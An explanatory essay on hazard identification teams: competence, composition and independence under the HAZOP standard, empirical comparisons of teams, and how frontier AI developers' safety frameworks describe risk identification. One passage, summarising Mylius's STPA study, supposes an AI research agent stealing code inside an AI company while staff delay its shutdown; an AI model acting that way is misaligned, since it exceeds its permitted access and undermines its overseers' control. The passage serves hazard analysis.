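# Competence, team composition and independence in hazard identification for AI

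## What does a hazard identification team do, and why does a safety case depend on who was in it?

Hazard identification is the part of safety engineering in which people list a system's hazards, or potential sources of harm, before anyone judges how likely or severe each one is. Engineers do this for trains, aircraft, nuclear plants and military equipment, mostly in team meetings, and nearly all their later safety work starts from that list.

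For example, a team studying the powered door of a metro train might write down that it could open between stations, close on a passenger's hand, or stay shut when people need to escape a fire. The engineers then estimate how often each hazard would happen and how bad it would be. They design a safeguard for each one, such as an interlock that keeps the door locked while the train moves, and test it.

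The manufacturer then has to convince somebody else, and in many industries it does so with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the developer usually writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether the system goes into service. Safety cases took hold after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, when critics of the older, rule-based approach complained that it did not push companies to look at the safety of their systems as a whole. Some critics think safety cases give false assurance because a good one is so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners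 believe they do.

### The hazard nobody listed

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "defensible" arguments. For the train door, the hard part to defend is the answer to a reviewer who asks whether there are any other hazards.

The manufacturer argues that the engineers have every hazard on the list under control, and that the list contains every hazard the door really has that matters. The second part is the completeness claim. All the estimates, interlocks and tests concern hazards already on the list, so an engineer could test those hazards for years without learning whether any are missing.

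Suppose a passenger steps aboard holding a dog on a thin lead, and the door closes with the dog still on the platform. The lead is too thin for the sensor to detect, so the train pulls away. If nobody on the team thought of this, the hazard list has three entries instead of four, and no blank row or failed test reveals the omission. No finite amount of evidence can prove that the list is complete, although one overlooked hazard is enough to disprove it.

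The team can check its list of hazards against accident records or a published taxonomy, or ask a second team to repeat the work. These outside checks help. But in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent incidents that caught the public's attention. They add that past incidents are a poor guide to kinds of incident that have yet to happen, and they cite earlier work warning that a taxonomy can give a misleading sense of completeness. Each check relies on another list that people drew up, and a second team may well share the first team's blind spots.

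Nobody can directly observe whether a list of hazards is complete, so safety engineers fall back on a process-based argument, asking others to trust the list because of how it was made and who made it. This is in slight tension with Buhl and colleagues' view that a safety case must ultimately show that the system is safe enough, not just that the developer followed a good process. Yet they suggest that a safety case for an AI model might include a report on how the developer identified the risks, with its method and any external verification, and the results of an expert consultation, with the experts' names. The names are there because the experts' competence is evidence that the list is complete. It can only ever be indirect evidence, though, and it is harder to say how much confidence it should add.

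### What happens in the room

A classical way to run the meeting is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The team takes the design one part at a time and states what that part should do. It then applies guide words such as NO, MORE and REVERSE to that intent, and asks what could cause each departure and what would follow. For example, a train door should open on the platform side once the train has stopped. NO gives a door that stays shut, and REVERSE gives a door that opens onto the track. A study leader, or facilitator, plans and runs the sessions, and the HAZOP standard has rules on who should lead and who should attend. But the guide words only produce questions. A team applying NO to "detects an obstruction" may spend ten minutes on broken sensors and never consider dog leads, unless somebody present has watched people board with dogs.

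### Competence, composition and independence

A manufacturer that cites "an expert, independent team" in its safety case makes several claims at once, and they can fail separately.

Competence is the demonstrated ability to do a particular task, including the knowledge, skill, experience and conduct it requires. It determines whether a person can see a hazard. Composition concerns whether the team's members together have every kind of knowledge needed. Independence is freedom from commercial, financial, career and project pressure that could change a judgement. It determines whether people who see a hazard will say so.

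Imagine that three manufacturers each assemble a team to study the same door.

Northern Doors hires control engineers from an outside consultancy who are excellent at their jobs and have no stake in the project. But none of them has worked on a platform, so nobody on the team knows how a crowd really boards a train, and the lead never comes up. The team is competent and independent, but its composition is inadequate.

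Eastern Doors uses its own people and chooses them well: a door engineer, a driver on loan from the operator, and a platform supervisor with twenty years' experience. The supervisor thinks of the lead within an hour. She also knows that a more sensitive sensor would delay delivery by four months, that the project director wants no delay, and that he decides whether she gets her next contract. Although the team has all the knowledge it needs, she either says nothing or mentions the lead and lets the others classify it as passenger misuse.

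At Western Doors, every role on the team is filled and every member comes from outside the company. But the platform expert has been in the job for only six weeks, all at a quiet terminus, and the study leader has never run a session before and hurries through the guide words. The team appears to have the right composition and independence, but it lacks competence.

All three companies end up with the same three-line list, but they need different fixes. More independence would not help Northern Doors, and another expert under the same director would do little for Eastern Doors. Some gaps are also easier for a reviewer to find than others. An attendance sheet shows most of what there is to know about composition, and employment records and past work give some evidence of competence. Independence is much harder to judge from documents, because minutes don't record concerns that people kept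 to themselves.

The properties can also interfere with each other. For example, a director who dislikes delay can leave the platform supervisor off the invitation list, so that a lack of independence causes a gap in the team's composition.

### How AI developers describe the work

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A HAZOP team can ask how a train door might deviate from its single function. A general-purpose model has no single function, and its developer may release it to millions of people who use it however they like. Ziosi and colleagues note that such systems strain methods that engineers first developed for bounded, deterministic ones.

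Most of what outsiders know about how developers look for hazards comes from the developers' safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's overall plan for assessing and reducing the risks of its AI models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of these frameworks. They mostly use the term "risk identification", which is somewhat wider than hazard identification because it also covers events, causes and consequences.

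The most common method is discussion among experts. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits it to holding workshops, with outside specialists "where relevant", to identify new catastrophic outcomes and new scenarios that could lead to them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares companies, describes one developer that runs new tests if its workshops find anything novel, and another that sets out no explicit process for unknown risks and relies on making its test environments more realistic. The Institute found no public framework for three companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a longer list of available practices, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, risk modelling, forecasting, and consultation with domain experts, users and affected communities.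 The list does not show which of these practices any company uses.

Ziosi and colleagues find that many developers' frameworks concentrate on a model's capabilities and tendencies, and give less systematic attention to its affordances (the tools and access it has) and the setting in which people use it. This is like a team assessing a train that studies the door motor closely but spends much less time on the platform.

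### The complaint that no method is named

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) reviewed what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had published. He found mentions of workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no description of a systematic method. He argues that without a systematic method, a developer cannot be highly certain that it has found every significant risk, and so cannot have a high-assurance safety case.

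Mylius proposes STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method already used in aviation, rail and defence. The analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. STPA defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough, such as a train moving with something caught in its door. The analysts then map who or what controls what, and ask whether each control action could cause a hazard if it is missing, if it is present, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or not long enough. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could come about. Mylius tried this on an imagined AI agent doing research inside an AI company. Asking about timing led him to a scenario in which a team spots the agent stealing code but delays the shutdown, because the company is racing its competitors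 and the security staff lack the authority to insist. A workshop on model capabilities could easily miss this scenario.

Mylius's study shows that STPA finds organisational hazards, but not whether it finds more of them than a good unstructured discussion would. He compared his results with an earlier sketch of a safety case, which he says was never meant to be exhaustive, and he had no second group working on the same problem without STPA. He also reports a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time over five months, found defects in a service. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging, but it is a judgement made in hindsight.

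Mylius's analysis began with eighteen hazards that he assumed an earlier threat-modelling exercise had supplied. A systematic method makes it much harder to skip a step after that point, but people still have to think of the initial hazards, so the claim of completeness still depends on who those people were.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had described the industry's practice more favourably a few months earlier. According to its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), most frameworks describe "structured exercises", and threat modelling works systematically from broad catastrophic contexts down to the specific outcomes where AI might help an attacker. This is more orderly than an informal discussion. But an exercise that starts from a known kind of catastrophe and attacker seems better suited to detailing hazards already identified than to finding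 new ones, and it leaves out accidents that involve no attacker.

### Whether later frameworks name one

Google DeepMind's vocabulary has moved towards what Mylius asked for. The company announced that its assessments would include "systematic risk identification" (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the relevant passage of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, it says it considers a wide range of risks and draws on its internal risk taxonomies, internal expertise and relevant outside research. The passage also mentions affordances, which partly answers the complaint about narrow focus, but it does not describe the steps staff follow.

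OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new Californian and European rules, refers to "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks but names none of them. OpenAI is more specific about what happens to a risk once somebody has raised it. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five criteria for the capabilities the company tracks: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria sort risks that have already been raised, and they can also exclude some, since a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure would fail the second criterion.

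Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, instead organises assessment around threat models, the specific ways in which Anthropic's models might do harm. It commits Anthropic to publishing Risk Reports that explain how these threat models fit together with capabilities and safeguards. The plan for AI that can automate key research includes review by at least one outside party who is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested". These criteria cover competence and independence rather well, but they don't cover team composition.

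Mylius's complaint still largely stands, judging by OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's own descriptions, but it concerns only what the companies publish. OpenAI calls its governance framework a publicly available summary, and its staff may well use HAZOP, STPA or something better in private. The published texts are also changing quickly. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

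A reviewer of a safety case will want to know why they should trust the hazard list. If the team recorded a HAZOP or an STPA, the reviewer can read the worksheets to see which questions the team asked and where it stopped. Without such a record, the reviewer has to rely mostly on who was on the team, and the published frameworks give even less information about that. Google DeepMind refers to "internal expertise" without saying which kinds. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts. One framework does bring experts into risk management, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no mention in it of anyone whose job is to challenge management's decisions.

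## What does the HAZOP standard ask of the study leader and the team?

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the international standard for HAZOP, IEC 61882, in 2001. The British standards body, BSI, reissued that edition word for word as *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001). The current edition is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). Both editions are guides, and nearly all their rules use the word "should". Companies follow them because a regulator, a customer or their own policy requires it.

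Primatech, a process safety consultancy, lists only the notable differences between the standard's two editions in its *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017). The most visible change is that HAZOP now officially identifies "risks" instead of "hazards", but several rules about people changed too. A rule missing from the list probably survived, though it may have been slightly reworded.

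### The study leader

The project manager usually starts the study and appoints the leader. Under the 2001 edition, the leader should have training and experience in leading HAZOPs and be "not closely associated with the design team and the project". The leader works out which skills the study needs, agrees who will attend, obtains accurate drawings, proposes the guide words, runs the sessions and makes sure someone records them.

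The leader needs experience because he decides when the team has finished with a question, and a beginner may accept the first plausible answer and move on. The leader also has to manage people. A leader who falls behind schedule is tempted to list the causes himself, and according to Lihou's practitioner's guide, *Hazard & Operability Studies*, the team then sits back and lets him dictate.

Lihou also explains the rule about distance by noting that a leader who has been too close to the project may not direct the team objectively. For example, a leader who chose the sensor for a train door already has an answer ready when somebody asks what the sensor could miss, and the discussion may end there.

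A study leader from outside the project still needs to understand the system. Lihou argues that the team will soon sideline a leader who doesn't understand the plant, though some practitioners think the leader only has to keep the meeting moving. He recommends that the leader prepare by studying the drawings, talking to the designers, and keeping private notes of likely trouble spots in case the team misses them.

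The 2016 edition makes this preparation more important, because the leader now generally decides beforehand which guide words to apply to which properties of the system. This saves time, but the team may never consider a combination that the leader leaves out, so Primatech advises leaders to let the team suggest others. The new edition also changes "conducts the study" to "facilitates the study", since finding the hazards is not necessarily the leader's job. IEC's general description of the method still includes the words "trained and experienced", and Primatech lists no change to the rule about distance.

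That rule requires less than full independence. A leader from a neighbouring department could satisfy it while reporting to the same director as the designers, and the manager who appoints the leader may be the person most worried about the delivery date. The 2001 edition also notes that leaders usually lack the authority to make anyone act on the team's recommendations.

### The rest of the team

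The 2001 edition always requires the viewpoints of the designer and the user. The designer explains how the system works, how a deviation could arise and how it would respond. The user explains the setting in which people operate the system, and how dangerous the deviation would be there. Lihou would always include someone with first-hand experience of daily operations, because the others may never have climbed into a vessel in breathing apparatus to repair it.

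The designer can't be independent of the design, and the rule about distance applies only to the leader. For everyone else, the standard relies on the tone of the meeting. The 2001 edition called for "positive thinking and frank discussion", and the 2016 edition calls for critical thinking in a frank and open atmosphere. This is good advice, but it would not have protected the platform supervisor at Eastern Doors, whose next contract depended on the project director.

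The recorder needs technical knowledge, good language skills and the ability to listen, because someone who can't follow an argument will record it incorrectly. The leader may also act as recorder, but typing leaves them less attention for the team's discussion.

Specialists need not attend every session, and a maintainer attends "when required". Lihou describes a core group of five that calls in other people for the sessions that need them, which keeps the meeting small without losing their knowledge. But a question about brakes may then arise when the brake engineer is absent.

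The 2016 edition adds that suppliers of major items, manufacturers and other stakeholders might also be needed. It says that the team should cover all relevant areas of knowledge and that the manager, with the leader's help, should ensure that each member is competent for the study. These additions state the requirements for composition and competence more directly than the old list of roles.

The two editions also differ on team size. The 2001 edition called for the smallest team with the necessary skills, "at least four persons and rarely more than seven", because larger teams work more slowly. The 2016 edition drops the numbers. Primatech presumes the drafters didn't want to set a norm that would be wrong for some studies. Lihou suggests about six people, and nine at most.

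If a contractor designed the system, the team should include people from both the contractor and the client, because the contractor knows the design and the client will have to use it. They also have different interests, so Lihou tries to keep their numbers balanced. He gives the example of a client who wants an extra alarm that the contractor considers unnecessary. If the arguments are evenly matched, the leader can ask the client to justify having the alarm or the contractor to justify leaving it out. Either request postpones the decision until people are calmer. But choosing which side must prove its case gives the leader, who is supposed to be neutral, a lot of influence over the outcome.

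### What the standard leaves open

Neither the 2001 role list nor the changes that Primatech describes specifies how much training or experience a leader needs. There is no examination, licence or minimum number of studies, so each company decides who qualifies. IEC doesn't certify compliance with its standards, although independent bodies may. If a manufacturer writes in its safety case that it held a HAZOP "in accordance with IEC 61882", a reviewer still has to ask for the leader's record.

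This is a large gap, because the 2001 edition warns that a study's success "depends greatly on the ability and experience of the study leader" and on the team members' knowledge and how they work together. The edition presents this as a lesson from practice and cites no experiment. It also discourages companies from replacing the leader with software that works through a checklist.

The HAZOP standard warns that a HAZOP cannot be guaranteed to identify every hazard, and that nobody should depend on HAZOP alone for a complex system. One reason is that the team examines one part at a time and can miss hazards that arise between parts. Another is that the team examines only what appears on the drawings. To reduce this last limitation, the 2016 edition suggests extra prompts, such as access and maintenance, and a final "common sense check" against a checklist.

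### Staffing a study of a train protection system

One of the standard's examples is a HAZOP of automatic train protection, the equipment that stops a train if it goes too fast. Antennae on the train pick up signals from the track about safe speeds and stopping points, and tachometers measure the train's speed. An on-board computer compares the two and applies the emergency brake if necessary.

Suppose that a metro operator has ordered this system from a contractor. A leader who follows the 2001 rules might fill the seats like this:

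| Seat | Person | A question for this person |
|---|---|---|
| Study leader | Consultant with no part in the project | Have we finished with this guide word? |
| Recorder | Signalling engineer from another project | Does the written entry match what the team meant? |
| Designer | Contractor's systems engineer | What does the computer do if the speed signal disappears? |
| User | Driver from the metro operator | What is the train usually doing when its wheels lock? |
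| Maintainer | Technician from the operator's depot | What changes when we replace the wheels? |
| Specialist | Radio engineer for the antennae, then a brake engineer | Could an antenna pick up the signal from the next track? |

There are six people in the room at any time, and both companies have a voice.

Now suppose the team has no train driver. It applies the guide word NO to the speed measurement. In BSI's sample worksheet, the cause is a sudden wheel lock, the consequence is that the equipment "may show zero speed", and the action is to check the protection against this. A designer who has never driven a train could write all of that, and it doesn't cover what happens to the train.

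A driver could explain that wheels tend to lock under braking on wet or leaf-covered rails, often on the way into a station. The train slides forward while the tachometer counts no wheel turns. If the computer also uses wheel turns to track the train's distance from the stopping point, it will place the train further back than it is. It may then allow too much speed when the wheels grip again.

Another row of the worksheet covers wheel spin, which can make the equipment show many different speeds. The action listed is "Check if this is a problem in practice". A driver might immediately say that it happens every wet morning on the same slope. The team could then ask what drivers do when the system keeps braking for no reason. Drivers might ask the control room for permission to switch it off, and the train would then run without protection. The block diagram for this example shows the antennae,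 tachometers, computer and brake, but no driver or off switch, so a team that works only from the diagram cannot apply guide words to either.

The worksheet lists three team members, DJ, JB and BA, which is one fewer than the edition's usual minimum. The initials don't show whether any of them represented the user. Another example, about an electronic valve, lists a development engineer, a system engineer and a quality manager. The drafters warn that all the examples are simplified, and one of those three may have represented the user. Still, a company that copied the example and ignored the rule could easily leave the user out.

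### What an outsider can learn from the record

The 2001 edition describes two methods of recording a HAZOP. In full recording, the team writes down the result of every combination of guide word and property, including those that revealed nothing. In recording by exception, it writes down only the hazards and problems it found, with the follow-up actions. The edition allows recording by exception as a minimum, to be used "with care" because it doesn't show how thorough the team was. Primatech lists no change to either method.

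The train protection worksheet uses recording by exception. It covers eight properties, such as the strength of the incoming signal and the speed measured by the tachometer. The edition lists eleven guide words, which gives 88 possible combinations, and the worksheet has twelve rows. Many of the other 76 would make no sense, and the worksheet is only a sample. But a reviewer of a real worksheet recorded this way couldn't tell whether the team had dismissed a missing combination or never considered it.

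For example, the worksheet has no row for LESS applied to the measured speed. A depot technician could suggest a cause. The tachometer counts wheel turns, so the computer needs the wheel diameter, which shrinks with wear. If the computer is set for worn wheels 780 mm across and the depot fits new 840 mm wheels without changing the setting, each turn carries the train 840/780, or about 1.08, times as far as the computer calculates. When the computer reads 80 km/h, the train is travelling at about 86 km/h.

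Recording by exception leaves no entry for LESS that a reviewer who knew about wheel wear could challenge. Full recording would have required the team to write one, even if it was only "no credible cause".

Full recording is slow and produces a lot of paper, from which somebody then has to extract the hazards. It also shows that the team asked a question, but not that anyone present could answer it, so a reviewer needs to know who attended. The 2001 edition calls for a list of members for each session. This is especially useful when specialists come and go, because the reviewer can check whether the brake engineer was there when the team discussed brakes. According to Primatech, the 2016 edition also calls for a list of the guide words and properties that the team used. Even when a team records by exception, this list shows which questions it planned to ask.

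Under the 2001 edition, the team should agree on the final report, and if it can't, the report should give the reasons. This helps an outvoted member, because a later reader can see the objection and reconsider it.

Primatech mentions no change to that rule, but the 2016 edition adds an official sign-off by the leader and a representative of management, preferably the manager who started the study. This prevents the manager from later claiming not to have seen the findings, but it also means that someone with a deadline to meet has to approve the final wording. The 2016 edition also drops a short section saying that companies or regulators might audit a HAZOP, including its personnel. Primatech thinks an application guide may be the wrong place for such a rule, but that somebody should certainly audit the studies. It notes that regulators in various jurisdictions already require this.

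## Do better leaders and better-composed teams find more hazards?

The HAZOP standard's warning about the importance of the leader and team is hard to test because nobody has a complete list of hazards to check a team's work against. Researchers have instead asked practitioners for their opinions, or given the same system to several teams and compared their hazard lists. A few have also checked hazard lists against accident records.

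### What practitioners believe

Practitioners mostly agree with the standard. Feltoe (2013) lists a competent leader first among his requirements for a good HAZOP, followed by a competent, available and compatible team. He also gives the leader the main responsibility for the quality of the review.

Alexandria Morrison, a risk consultant and certified HAZOP leader, surveyed 35 leaders, scribes and team members from industries such as oil and gas, chemicals and distilling. TÜV Rheinland's *Rethinking HAZOP Leadership*, an extract from her dissertation, reports the results. The respondents considered a leader's technical competence essential, but 66% rated interpersonal skills as equally important and 26% rated them higher. They thought team members contributed more when the leader communicated clearly, listened and stayed neutral.

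This survey measured what participants believe, not how many hazards their teams found. Participants can remember a leader who interrupted people, but not a hazard that nobody mentioned. If a leader hurries the team past a serious hazard, the meeting may seem efficient to them. Morrison calls her findings indicative because the sample was small. TÜV Rheinland published them alongside an advertisement for a course in risk management.

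Companies don't always treat the choice of leader as important. Wincek and Prejean write in *Beyond Technical Competency* that some people become leaders of hazard analyses because "someone has to do it", although most then receive formal training in the techniques.

### Two teams, one system

The UK Ministry of Defence paid two contractors to develop competing designs for the same vehicle-mounted equipment. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) used this competition as an experiment. Both contractors worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects. An assessor judged their main safety engineers to be of a similar standard. They spent 344 and 350 hours on three tasks related to hazard identification.

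Halfway through, an independent safety auditor compared the two hazard logs. Excluding some optional features that the Ministry later abandoned, Contractor 1 had listed 45 hazards and Contractor 2 had listed 33. Together the logs contained 56 different hazards, of which only 22 were in both. Some of the missed hazards were not obscure. In one comparison, only Contractor 1 had listed excessive vibration, and only Contractor 2 had listed inadequate ventilation.

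By the end of the assessment phase, one contractor had identified 40 hazards and the other 41. Of the 46 distinct hazards, 35 were on both lists. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the work had matured. But a different auditor made the second comparison, and matching hazards takes judgement. For example, one contractor wrote "human error" where the other had separate entries for stress, training and manuals. A more lenient auditor would have found more matches. The two designs also differed, so some hazards may have belonged to only one.

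The contractors' teams were too alike for the experiment to show what competence adds, but it does show how much two hazard lists can differ when competence is about equal. If a company found 45 hazards under an experienced leader and 33 under a beginner, the difference alone wouldn't show that the leader's experience mattered, because the Ministry's contractors differed by the same amount with no such contrast between their leaders.

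Potts, Anderson and colleagues ran a similar comparison at a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots (*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, 2014). They formed two groups of five, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group spent two hours on SWIFT, in which facilitators ask "what if" questions about each step of the work. The other spent six hours, including lunch, on a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the team asks how each step could fail and then scores the failures.

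The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the FMEA group listed 72. Of the SWIFT group's risks, 17 had a full match on the FMEA list, 11 had a partial match and 33 had none. The lists also differed on serious risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to twelve risks that it wanted to analyse further, and seven of them had no counterpart on the SWIFT list.

The groups differed in method, time and people, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. But Potts and colleagues argue that a structured method should largely overcome differences between participants, in which case two matched groups should have produced much more similar lists.

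### What agreement between teams is worth

It is tempting to conclude that teams have done well when their lists agree. Caseley and colleagues made this idea precise with capture-recapture, a technique that biologists use to count animals. The biologists catch some animals, tag them and release them, and then see how many tags turn up in a second catch. For hazards, one team's list is the tagged group and the other team's list is the second catch:

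Estimated total = (hazards on list 1 × hazards on list 2) / hazards on both lists

At the halfway point, the Ministry's contractors gave an estimate of 45 × 33 / 22 = 67.5 hazards, so eleven or twelve were missing from both logs. At the end the estimate was 40 × 41 / 35 = 46.9, about one more than the 46 they had already listed. Potts and colleagues used a variant of the formula, counted each partial match as half a match, and estimated that the clinic had about 190 risks, of which its two groups had listed roughly 110.

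The formula assumes that the lists are statistically independent, meaning a hazard found by one team is no more likely than any other to be on the other team's list. This is different from independence in the sense of freedom from pressure. Two teams could be entirely free to speak and still overlook the same hazards because they had the same training.

Suppose a train door has 100 hazards and five analysts each find 40 of them. Each analyst has a 0.6 chance of missing a given hazard. If their findings are statistically independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so together they find about 92 hazards.

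Now suppose that none of the analysts has ever worked on a platform, and that half the hazards are invisible to anyone who hasn't. Each analyst finds 80% of the other 50 hazards, which is still 40. But together they find only 50 × (1 − 0.2⁵), or almost exactly 50. On average, the two cases look like this:

| | No shared blind spot | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards each analyst finds | 40 | 40 |
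| Hazards any two analysts have in common | 16 | 32 |
| Total that two lists suggest | 40 × 40 / 16 = 100 | 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 |
| Hazards all five find between them | 92 | 50 |

The analysts with the shared blind spot agree twice as often, but they miss half the hazards. A reviewer who compared any two of their lists would estimate that there were 50 hazards in total and conclude that the team had found all of them.

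This makes the Ministry's final figures less reassuring. The estimate of 46.9 covers hazards that people like the contractors' engineers could see, and both sets of engineers had similar backgrounds and followed the same standard. Caseley and colleagues caution that the result can be biased if some hazards are easier to find than others.

The estimate can also be too high. If two teams describe the same hazard in different words and nobody notices the match, the formula adds hazards that don't exist. This may have happened at the clinic, where the two researchers who matched the lists agreed only moderately at first. The two methods may also have led the groups to different kinds of risk, which would reduce the overlap even if few risks remained to be found.

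### Hazards that every team missed

To find hazards that every team missed, researchers need information that didn't come from the teams. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) used hospital incident reports for this. Two teams from different hospitals in the same English trust had separately carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Potts and colleagues report that few risks appeared on both teams' lists.

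Shebl and colleagues then found 22 relevant incidents staff had reported over three years. Thirteen were of types the teams had identified. Of the other nine, seven involved omitted doses and two involved drugs prescribed by the wrong route of administration. Neither team had listed omitted doses, which were the most common failure in the incident database.

These teams disagreed about many failures, yet both missed the most common one, omitted doses. Capture-recapture could not have revealed this. The sample is small and includes only what staff chose to report, but omitted doses are an ordinary hazard. A HAZOP team that applied the guide word NO to "the nurse gives the dose" would probably have raised them within minutes, so a suitable prompt can sometimes make up for what a team overlooks.

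A wider team might have helped too. The researchers invited seventy staff, but only fourteen took part. When they later showed the results to those who hadn't taken part, three senior doctors replied. One pointed out that the teams had left out failures in checking for allergies and in recording the patient's weight and age. Nobody knows how many failures a different fourteen people would have found.

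Earlier investigations at the warfarin clinic had identified communication with other services, especially family doctors, as a major problem, but both workshops largely missed it. Potts and colleagues mainly blame the diagram of the work that the facilitators gave both groups, which stopped at the edge of the clinic's own responsibilities. Poor team composition could also explain the omission, since no family doctor or patient was present. Neither group mentioned needle safety either. The clinic takes blood samples and pharmacists run it, so the participants probably knew enough to raise the issue.

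Nine of the ten participants still thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on practitioners' opinions of what makes a study successful.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, looked at a wider range of accidents. They collected descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They judged that HAZOP and three other methods would have identified 55% of the contributing factors overall. The share was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors were among the hardest factors to identify.

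This pattern fits the standard's advice to include users and, when necessary, maintainers. But Suokas and Pyy were evaluating methods and did not compare teams with and without a maintainer. They also worked backwards from incidents, and people who know what went wrong can easily overestimate what a team would have thought of.

### Seven teams at an ammonia store

The European Commission partly funded two exercises in which many teams analysed the risks of a chemical plant. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou report in *ASSURANCE* (2000) that the eleven teams in the first exercise, which ran from 1988 to 1990, reached very different final results. The organisers couldn't trace the reasons in enough detail, so the Commission supported a second exercise, also called ASSURANCE.

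This time, seven teams from government bodies, research institutes, a university and a consultancy studied an ammonia store. It had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, pipelines, and places to load and unload ships and trucks. The teams visited the plant together for two days and received the same answers to their questions. They then chose their own methods, which included HAZOP, SWIFT and standard checklists.

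*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events. This is the strongest evidence here that a competent team will find the most important hazards, whichever method it uses.

The evidence also comes from a rather favourable case. Engineers have stored ammonia for a long time, and an experienced team will know that tanks can rupture and loading arms can break. The exercise excluded detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, where Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to do worst. The teams also defined which events were important, so an event that all seven overlooked couldn't be counted as missed.

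Lauridsen and colleagues themselves warn that their conclusion would be misleading if applied to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify possible hazards and preventive measures. For example, every team might list a broken connection between a truck and its unloading arm, while only one thinks of a driver pulling away too early. An engineer needs to know that the driver might do this to design a safeguard against it.

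The organisers never published the detailed comparison of the teams' lists, so outsiders can't calculate the overlap. They did publish the teams' estimates of how often certain accidents would happen. Teams could agree that an accident was possible but disagree about how often it would happen. For the truck's unloading arm, the highest estimate was thousands of times the lowest.

### Whether experience helps

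Suokas's 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, came closer to testing competence. Suokas had people separately analyse the same workplace or process, using either HAZOP or a method called work safety analysis. Caseley and colleagues report that competence and experience affected the results, but not always in the expected direction. In one case, the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards.

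A single case is weak evidence. The experienced analyst may have ignored trivial hazards or grouped several under one heading, or may have assumed that a familiar system had no unexpected hazards. We can't tell which of these happened from the number of hazards alone.

The HAZOP results varied as well. Suokas measured reliability as the share of the hazards found by all participants together that one person or team found. Reliability reached 100% in only one of three studies, and it fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted deviations that could lead to accidents and permanent features that made accidents more likely. Suokas attributed many omissions to the search itself, since HAZOP is more like a set of rules of thumb than an algorithm. The dissertation's recommendations include better training for analysts, which is sensible, but the recommendation isn't evidence that training works.

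The number of hazards an analyst finds can also be a misleading measure of how useful they are to a team. In the earlier example, five analysts with no platform experience each find 40 of the door's 100 hazards, and together they find 50. Suppose a platform supervisor replaces one of them, and she finds 40% of the 50 hazards that the others could not see and none of the rest. Her list of 20 hazards is the shortest on the team, but all 20 are new. The four remaining analysts still find almost 50 between them, so the team now finds about 70.

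A sixth engineer like the other five would have added almost nothing, because the team had already found nearly all the hazards its members could see. Under these assumptions, composition matters much more than individual competence. But if each engineer found only 10% of the visible hazards, more skilled engineers could add a lot. A manager would therefore need some idea of whether skill or composition was limiting the team before choosing whom to add.

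### What a leader can change

The arithmetic is based on people working alone, but members of a HAZOP team talk to each other. One member's remark can lead another to a hazard that neither would have found alone. Conversation can also make the members' ideas more alike, and the leader has some control over this.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes a small example from lung radiotherapy. A facilitator at a British centre listed 34 ways treatment could go wrong and sent the list to each team member for scoring. The team then met, removed two and added four. The small number of changes could mean that the facilitator's list was already good and nearly complete. But people who receive a nearly finished list may spend their time correcting it instead of looking for other hazards. Lihou similarly warned that a team sits back when its leader supplies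 the causes. To find out, the facilitator could have asked everyone to write a list before seeing the prepared one.

Writing first also helps with production blocking, the psychologists' term for losing ideas while waiting to speak. If a leader gives everyone five quiet minutes with a guide word and then collects the answers, nobody has to hold an idea in mind while someone else talks. The team still needs to discuss the answers, because a designer may know that one of them is impossible and a driver may know that another happens every week.

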